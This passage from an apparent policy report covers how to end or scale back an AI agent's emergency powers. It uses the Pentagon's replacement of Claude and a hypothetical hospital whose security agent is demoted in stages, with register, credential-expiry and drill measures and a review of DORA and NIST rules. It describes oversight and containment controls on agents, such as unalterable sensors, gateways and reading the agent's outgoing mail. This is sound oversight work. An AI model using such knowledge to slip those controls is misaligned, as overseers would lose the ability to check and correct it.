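Accounts of the replacements' quality also differ. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. The models may have improved between the two accounts, and people may have got used to them. Neither source offered test results. Air Force Times quotes an expert who called continued use of Claude after the blacklisting "the clearest signal" of its value to the Pentagon, but people will keep using even a mediocre tool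 when they have no replacement.

The amount that the Pentagon and its contractors spent on removing Claude is still unknown. The removal could still have been expensive even though it was finished within five weeks of the deadline, because an organisation can work faster by paying for overtime and extra contractors, or by delaying other projects. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that is a supplier's loss, and the designation reached well beyond the military's own use of Claude.

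### Was relying on one model the mistake?

Michael thinks the Pentagon's error was depending on a single model, whether or not it had a dispute with the model's maker. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, he said, troops would have been left with an inferior tool. His solution is to have several models available on the same terms.

Lockheed Martin's response to the order supports him. The arms manufacturer said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on one supplier of language models. The company had an interest in sounding calm, and no later report shows whether its forecast held. But the forecast is plausible, because a second model that already had security approval would have removed much of the wait for recertification. It wouldn't have helped as much with Maven's prompts, the custom agents or users' habits unless teams had also kept these working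 with both models.

Having a second supplier also doesn't settle who decides how the military may use AI. OpenAI sought protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's, and had to amend its agreement after a public backlash. The Pentagon could have the same kind of dispute with any of its new suppliers, but it would now be in a stronger position because it could move the work to another supplier.

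None of this would have made it much easier to stop using language models altogether. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT, Grok and other models rather than demoting it to a smaller role. Maven still needs a model to sort intelligence, and analysts still rely on one to find what they need. If Hegseth had ordered analysts to work without AI again, the approvals for OpenAI and xAI would not have helped, and the military would have needed enough trained analysts, older software that still worked, or a decision to examine fewer targets.

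The only direct evidence about demotion comes from the staff who returned to Excel, because they took work back from the model. Their experience is mildly encouraging, since they still knew how to query the data and had a tool for it. But Claude had been on their networks for less than two years, and the reports don't include how long they worked this way or how much they left undone.

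## How to keep demotion affordable

The Pentagon had no approved alternative to Claude when it ordered the removal, so it had to finish security reviews and rebuilding within six months. An organisation that gives an agent emergency powers is in a better position because it intends from the first day to demote the agent and can prepare before much depends on it.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group spends $15,000 a month on preparation, and this cuts the monthly growth in the cost of demotion from $100,000 to $20,000. On day 30, demotion would cost $120,000 instead of $200,000. It would remain worthwhile until month 31 instead of month 6.2. The group divides the money among five measures, again with invented figures:

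| Measure | Monthly cost | Growth in demotion cost without it | Growth with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who work without the agent, and drills | $8,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 |
| Register of dependent systems and reasons for changes | $3,000 | $50,000 | $6,000 |
| Separate source of credentials | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Limits on the agent's commitments | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Independent review of the emergency | $2,000 | – | – |
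| Total | $15,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The review doesn't make demotion cheaper. The group pays for it because it might otherwise never agree that the emergency is over.

### People who work without the agent

Two network engineers and two help desk staff do part of the agent's work by hand. Each month, the engineers each spend 40 hours on suspect machines and firewall changes, and the help desk staff each spend 25 hours issuing credentials. At $75 an hour for the engineers and $40 for the help desk staff, this costs $8,000 a month.

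Lambiotte's model suggests keeping a few people in full practice rather than giving everyone a little, even though sharing practice might seem fairer. If people lose and regain skill at the same rate, a person's long-run skill in the model equals the share of time they work unaided. If ten people each work without AI one day in five, all ten end up with about a fifth of full skill, and none of them can do the job properly. If two people always work unaided and eight never do, the average is the same but the group has two experts. Real people probably retain more from weekly practice, so this arithmetic exaggerates the difference. Still, the result fits Lambiotte's finding that the skill of people who don't use AI matters most for a group's return to unaided work.

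The group would be in trouble if one of its four specialists resigned, so it replaces one of each pair every three months. In the model, a complete beginner who practises full time reaches about 93% of full skill in 13 weeks.

Everyone else would lose their skills more slowly if their tools kept them engaged, Lambiotte suggests. The agent could, for example, ask help desk staff to choose a nurse's level of access before it shows its own answer. In the model, slower skill loss delays lasting dependence but doesn't help a group that has already lost the skill.

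Practice keeps people skilled but doesn't give them enough hours to do the work. Issuing credentials used to take two full-time jobs' worth of work, which two people working 25 hours a month can't cover. The group therefore decides in advance which other work, such as rebuilding laptops, will wait after a demotion, and gets the department heads to agree while nobody is in a hurry.

A drill tests whether all this is enough. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cyber security agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), recommends drills for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) Drills work for demotion too. One evening a month, the hospital group suspends the agent's emergency powers at one hospital for four hours, and the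 people on shift do its work. An engineer stands by to restore the powers at once if patients are at risk. The group records how long a locked-out nurse waits and how many connections fail. It starts with a quiet weekday evening and works up to a Saturday night.

Drills mostly reveal links that systems use often. If a system contacts the agent once a quarter, the chance that it does so during a particular four-hour drill is about 0.2%. The group needs another way to find rarely used links.

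### A register and a separate source of access

Each system goes on a register before it connects to the agent. The entry names the system's owner and records what the system gets from the agent, what happens if the agent doesn't respond, and what the system could use instead. NIST similarly suggests that an inventory of AI systems include links to source code, incident response plans and the names of people to contact.

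The hospital group has the agent's gateway reject requests from systems that aren't on the register, because busy teams will skip a form that nobody checks. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted connections for an agent's own network access, and the gateway applies the same idea to requests sent to the agent.

The gateway can't stop someone from copying the agent's output into a shared folder, so the group puts an expiry time on every list the agent produces. Any system that finds an expired list reports a fault. With a 24-hour limit, the email system in the earlier example would have reported its outdated quarantine list before the laptop was infected on day 33.

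The register also records the agent's one-sentence reason for each firewall change. These reasons and the list of owners account for most of the register's saving.

When the scanner firm's agent needs to read the list of approved connections, the elevated agent sends a request to a separate access service instead of granting access in its own name. The service checks the request against fixed rules and issues a credential under the administrator's authority within seconds. The administrator can later revoke the elevated agent's permission without cutting off anyone else.

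An attacker who took over the access service could let in anybody, so the rules have to be narrow. Each credential should expire after 30 days unless a person renews it. Otherwise, a month of automatic approvals will remain in force after the agent loses its role. Microsoft advises that every system receiving an agent's request check the agent's current role itself, rather than rely on a check made earlier in the chain. This would also stop requests the agent queued before its demotion.

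### Limits on what the agent can promise

On the day of the emergency grant, the hospital group publishes a notice on its website. The notice gives the date the agent's authority ends and explains that any arrangement longer than 30 days needs a named manager's signature. Every message from the agent links to it. A supplier that has seen the notice would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could promise 90 days of access. The notice would also help if a court treated the agent as the group's tool, because the supplier would know the group didn't expect a longer promise.

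The agent's tools enforce the limit by rejecting any contract that runs too long. The agent could still make a promise in an ordinary email, so a member of the procurement team reads its outgoing messages each day.

The limit would have made three of the four commitments in the earlier ledger easier to deal with. The laboratory supplier's access would have ended on day 50 instead of day 110, so an engineer's daily checks after day 30 would have cost $1,500 instead of $6,000. Renting backup storage by the month might have cost $5,000 instead of $4,000, but the group could have ended the rental without paying $15,000. The hourly exchange with the other hospital's agent would have lapsed on day 42 unless people at both hospitals had renewed it. Deciding whether to renew it would have given them a reason to discuss a simpler feed.

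A time limit doesn't work for the assurance to patients, because a promise to keep somebody's place on a waiting list is useless if it expires before the appointment. The press office has to approve statements like that before the agent publishes them, even though approval will sometimes take an hour when the agent could have posted the statement in a second.

### Deciding that the emergency is over

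The chief information officer signed the grant, the night engineers like the agent, and its supplier earns more while the role lasts. None of them should decide alone whether the emergency has ended. NIST notes that having different people develop and assess an AI system may help counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy. The hospital group could hire an outside security specialist for ten hours a month at $200 an hour. The specialist shouldn't come from a firm that sells incident response, since such a firm profits from long emergencies.

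On the first day, before anyone has become attached to the agent's role, the group writes down the conditions for ending it. These might include 14 days without confirmed activity by the attackers, and repairs to every weakness they used. The specialist also needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as traffic records from a sensor that the agent can't alter.

The sensor's records are a better test of the agent than a sample of its alarms, because they also cover activity that the agent missed. A sample also leaves too much uncertainty. At ten minutes each, the specialist could examine 60 alarms in a month. Even if all 60 were false, as many as 5% of the agent's alarms could still be real, at 95% confidence. An agent that raises 50 alarms a night might then be finding two or three real intrusions every night.

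The role starts to wind down on its expiry date unless the specialist states in writing that the emergency continues. Demotion is therefore the default, and someone has to justify an extension.

### Demoting the hospital's agent in stages

In the original example, the agent lost all its emergency powers at once, at midnight on day 30. The hospital group can instead write the grant so that the powers are reduced in stages over four weeks. Before each stage, the group moves the systems on the register to their new source of approval.

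| Days | Power the agent loses | What takes over | What the group measures | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31–37 | Dealing with suppliers | A named procurement officer | Time to confirm a connection | A clinical supplier waits over four hours |
| 38–44 | Reissuing credentials | Help desk | Time from call to working login | More than one caller in 20 waits over 30 minutes |
| 45–51 | Changing firewall rules | Network team, using the agent's drafts | Failed connections between hospital systems | Failures exceed twice the level before the attack |
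| 52–58 | Isolating machines | A fixed rule for known malware, and an on-call engineer | Time to isolate a harmless test machine | Isolation takes over 15 minutes |

The group takes back supplier dealings first because they create new commitments, and because taking them back was worthwhile even at month 7 in the earlier example. Credentials come next because failures show up quickly, since a nurse who can't log in will phone the help desk. The network team gets another week to study the firewall before it takes over the rules. The group takes back isolation last because speed matters most there if the attackers return.

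The agent keeps read access to the firewall's configuration throughout, so it can answer questions. It can also record what it would have done at each stage. The network team should treat this record as a list of cases to review, not as proof that the agent would have done better.

A one-week stage includes the Sunday backup but may miss the month-end payroll and the quarterly recovery test, so the group runs both during the firewall stage, when the engineers are watching for failures.

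The pause levels are based on how the hospitals performed before the attack, not on how the agent performs. Suppose the agent reissues a credential in 20 seconds and the help desk used to take 12 minutes. If the group paused whenever staff were slower than the agent, it would pause on the first morning and never resume. Any threat to a patient's safety justifies a pause, whatever the averages are.

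During a pause, the agent gets back only the power it lost most recently, and it automatically loses that power again after 72 hours. Whoever requests the pause has to name the fault and the person who will repair it. A second pause in the same stage needs the outside specialist's agreement.

These limits are necessary because each pause seems to cost little. If dealing with suppliers causes $10,000 of the role's $30,000 in monthly net harm and the other three powers account equally for the rest, three more days of any one power cost at most $1,000. A manager who considers only the next three days will nearly always agree to a pause, much as a group that renews a grant every 30 days never demotes the agent. The group therefore allows nine days of pauses in total. Once it has used them, it can accept slower service for a while or request a permanent role through its ordinary approval process.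 If attackers return, it issues a new emergency grant with its own expiry date, so that nobody can extend the old one to cover a different attack.

On the same figures, the staged plan causes about $10,000 more net harm than ending everything on day 30. That seems a reasonable price for discovering a broken login process before also losing the firewall expertise.

### What existing rules require

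Financial regulators already demand planning of this kind. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Under Article 28, they must also have an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function, so that they can leave without disrupting their business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the service to clients. Exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. Article 30 requires contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the service in-house.

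A bank could comply fully with Article 28 of DORA and still be unable to demote its agent. The article lets the bank plan a move to another provider, so a plan to put a second company's agent in the same wide role may satisfy the requirement. The bank must plan for events that include a supplier's failure, worse service and the end of the contract, but demotion usually leaves the contract in place. The article's exit rules do not cover an agent that a bank builds and runs itself. A hospital group that borrowed DORA's approach would need to add a plan for narrowing the agent's role, with prices agreed in advance for the narrower service and for the supplier's help with the handover.

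Little is known about whether exit plans make leaving a supplier cheaper. In June 2026, EU supervisors published their first report on major technology incidents under DORA. Third-party dependencies caused nearly a third of the incidents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, from the EU markets regulator ESMA, reports that the direct impact on clients was generally limited. That could reflect good preparation or incidents that were easy to contain. Incident reports also can't measure the cost of leaving a supplier, because a firm usually recovers from an outage by waiting for the same supplier to fix it.

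The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (July 2026) reports that the European Central Bank has pressed the heads of large banks to resolve open findings without delay. The statement is more about attackers who use AI than about agents that banks rely on. It encourages firms to include AI components in their inventories, map dependencies and have fallback and rollback plans for automated patching. The suggestions in its annex add no new requirements.

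Since the 2008 financial crisis, large banks have also had to plan for their own failure. A resolution plan explains how the authorities could restructure or wind up a bank while its essential services continue. DORA supports this by requiring technology suppliers to cooperate with the officials in charge. But a plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was in crisis in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the resolution plan it had for the bank. In this report's terms, that was closer to replacement than to demotion. This is only one case, and the takeover may have been the better choice, but a hospital board could easily face the same temptation to keep everything running under a new name.

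NIST's framework for AI risk, the best known in America, is voluntary. Under Govern 1.7 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023), which covers decommissioning, organisations should be able to phase out AI systems without increasing risk. NIST's accompanying suggestions cover business continuity, users' concerns, and upstream and downstream systems. Under Manage 2.1, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", which is the closest the framework comes to a fallback for demotion.

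Under Manage 2.4, NIST's provision on deactivation, organisations should assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". An elevated agent that still isolates machines accurately on day 60 might never meet that test. The hospital group can close this gap by making the end date part of the agent's intended use when it writes the grant. In its guidance on the provision, reproduced by myctrl.tools, NIST also encourages organisations to plan for the effects of both temporary and permanent decommissioning, so the guidance can cover a trial demotion.

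NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The revision could still change the wording of the decommissioning provisions, though those instructions don't concern them.

The US bank regulator's general 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a separate framework for them. It recommends stronger controls where an agent's failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. By that standard, a basic program that can move money may need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts documents. The same reasoning supports demotion, since an agent that drafts tickets can do less damage than the same agent with control of the firewall. The framework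 also includes resilience, meaning a bank should be able to contain an agent's failure and recover from it while critical work continues.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. They include ways to block or stop an agent quickly, and checks on containment before agents resume work. These measures help when an agent misbehaves, but the hospital group must work out for itself how to end the role of an agent that has behaved well. More guidance is likely, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's incident response guidelines as one area for future work.

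### Whether the preparation is worth its price

Each month of preparation costs $15,000, and saves $80,000 if the hospital group later demotes the agent. On those savings alone, preparation is worth the cost if the chance of demotion is above about 19%. An organisation that thinks the chance is lower has probably stopped treating the role as temporary, and should put it through the approval process for permanent roles.

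The 19% figure assumes that the group would demote the agent at any price, for example because a regulator had ordered it to. A group that is free to choose would keep the agent after month 6.2 if it hadn't prepared, so it can't count the whole avoided bill as a saving. By month 12, preparation would have cost $180,000. Demotion would then cost $340,000 and save $720,000, a gain of $380,000 that the group would have missed without preparing. Preparing is worthwhile in that case only if there was at least a 47% chance that the group would want to demote the agent. After about month 18, preparation costs more than the gain even if demotion is certain. The case for preparing is therefore strongest when the emergency is likely to last a few months, or when somebody else might force the group to demote the agent.

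Reserve staff are the most doubtful expense. They cost $8,000 a month and reduce the cost of demotion by $19,000, so they are worth paying for only if the chance of demotion is above 42%, even assuming the group would demote the agent whatever the cost. The register is worth paying for if that chance is above about 7%. If the group dropped the specialists and drills but kept the other measures, preparation would cost $7,000 a month and demotion would remain worthwhile until about month 16.

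That might be the right choice for a small hospital, but the calculation leaves out what the specialists do during the emergency. If the agent's supplier has an eight-hour outage while ransomware is spreading, four people who can isolate machines and issue credentials may be worth far more than $8,000. Several hospitals could also share a team, but it would need regular shifts at each one, because even skilled specialists wouldn't otherwise know why the network is set up the way it is.

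Preparation can slow the response when speed matters most. An engineer who is trying to save the pharmacy's servers shouldn't have to stop and fill in a register, and the group can postpone most of the work. Delaying all five measures by three days would add about $8,000 to the cost of demotion, which is small compared with the harm an hour's delay could do during an attack. For those three days, the group needs only measures that take the engineers no time, such as expiry dates, a label on every emergency permission and the notice to suppliers. It can prepare these and the access service before any attack. By the fourth day, somebody should be filling in the register from the gateway's logs.

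A second AI supplier would protect the hospital group from an outage or a large price rise, and EU law requires financial firms to consider using different providers. But it would not help if help desk staff have forgotten how to issue credentials, because the second agent would issue them too. If both agents have worked on the network, the engineers may also have two sets of notes to reconcile. The group can test whether its staff can manage without AI by switching off both agents during a drill.

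Drills can also turn into a formality. The trade publication EM360Tech complains that too many resilience tests at financial firms measure whether people completed the plan rather than whether they recovered. That is one outlet's judgement, but the temptation is obvious when everyone knows the date. The night shift can clear its queue beforehand, and the manager can put the best engineer on duty. The EU's standard for financial firms, *Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), requires tests to assess whether critical functions can continue.

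The hospital group could let the outside specialist choose the night and tell only the engineer on standby. Before some drills, the specialist could also connect a harmless test program to the agent through a shared folder, without registering it. If the shift reports a successful evening and nobody has noticed that the program stopped working, the drill wasn't thorough enough.
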